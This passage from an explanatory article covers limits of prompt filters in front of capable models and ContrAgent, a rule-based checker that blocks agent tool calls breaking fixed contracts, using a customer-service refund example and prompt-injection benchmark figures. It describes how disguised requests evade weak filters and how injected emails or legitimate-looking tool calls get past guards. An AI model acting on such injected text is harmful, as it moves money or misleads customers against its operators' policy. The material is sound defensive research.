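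Ball and colleagues prove that such models exist but concede that the ones in their proofs are contrived. An ordinary chatbot doesn't solve hidden puzzles and obey the result. Ball and colleagues argue, however, that weaknesses once thought artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. The practical lesson is probably that a small filter in front of a much more capable model may fail to interpret a prompt that the model can interpret.

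Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals. Anthropic's probe has such access, so the theorems about prompts don't directly apply to it, but that doesn't prove the probe works. Checking the model's answer also helps in practice, because a disguised request often produces a recognisably harmful answer. It can't help in the last case in the table, where the filter can't work out the harmful consequences of the answer, as with a business plan that quietly excludes certain clients.

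### A refund limit

With an agent, a guard can check actions as well as text. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* introduces ContrAgent, a system that checks each tool call against fixed rules without using a language model. Suppose a customer-service agent can issue refunds of up to $42 after approval. The assumption is that the company's policy service supplies valid authorisation data. The guarantee is

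$$(\neg\,\text{refund}\ \ \text{until}\ \ \text{approval})\ \wedge\ \text{always}\,(\text{refund}\Rightarrow \text{amount}\le 42)$$

ContrAgent turns the assumption and the guarantee into small state machines and updates them at each step. The contract is "active" while neither part has permanently failed, "fail" once the guarantee is beyond repair, and "idle" once the assumption is. In one session the verdicts might be:

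| Proposed step | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | Active | Runs |
| Refund $30 | Fail, because there is no approval | Blocked |
| Obtain approval | Active | Runs |
| Refund $50 | Fail, because the amount is over $42 | Blocked |
| Refund $30 | Active | Runs |

ContrAgent removes a blocked call from its record and reports to the agent which rule the call broke, so the session can continue. It also blocks steps that would permanently break the assumption, because the refund limit applies only while the assumption holds.

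Some rules can be broken only when the session ends. If every refund needs a later confirmation, the agent can send it at any time before then, so ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end and records a failure if it does nothing. Designers also have to choose the right quantity to limit. The limit above applies to each call, so three refunds of $40 would all pass. A limit on the session's total would stop the second refund.

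The check works even if a prompt injection has completely deceived the model, much as the action guards' bounds hold no matter what proposes the action. An email may persuade the agent that a customer deserves $5,000, but the amount in the tool call is still over $42. For the check to work, the agent must have no other way to move money, and the approval must come from something the attacker can't forge.

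On a benchmark of customer-service procedures, an agent without a guard completed 91% of permitted tasks but handled only 32% of forbidden ones correctly. Writing the rules into its prompt raised correct handling of forbidden tasks to 94% but lowered completion of permitted tasks to 64%. With ContrAgent, the agent completed 90% of permitted tasks and handled 98% of forbidden ones correctly. When the agent used a weaker model, it handled only 45% of forbidden tasks correctly with the rules in its prompt, compared with 98% with ContrAgent.

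ContrAgent also reduced the success rate of recorded prompt injections against GPT-4o from 47.7% to 11.1%, while the agent's completion rate on normal tasks fell from 72.6% to 71.8%. It blocked actions whose target, such as a recipient, came from untrusted text and was not legitimate for the task. The benchmark supplied much of the information about which targets were legitimate, which a company would have to provide itself. The attackers didn't know about the contracts. Another version cut the attack success rate to 0.79%, but it had learned its rules from the same attacks.

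Across 22 models, 82% of the attacks that got through involved no harmful tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others made it reply with a bad answer. A contract on tool calls can't prevent lies, dangerous advice or insults in a reply. The other 18% used tool calls with legitimate values, such as a permitted recipient, so the guard allowed them. In the refund example, a fraudster who convinces both the agent and the approver that a parcel never arrived can still collect $42.
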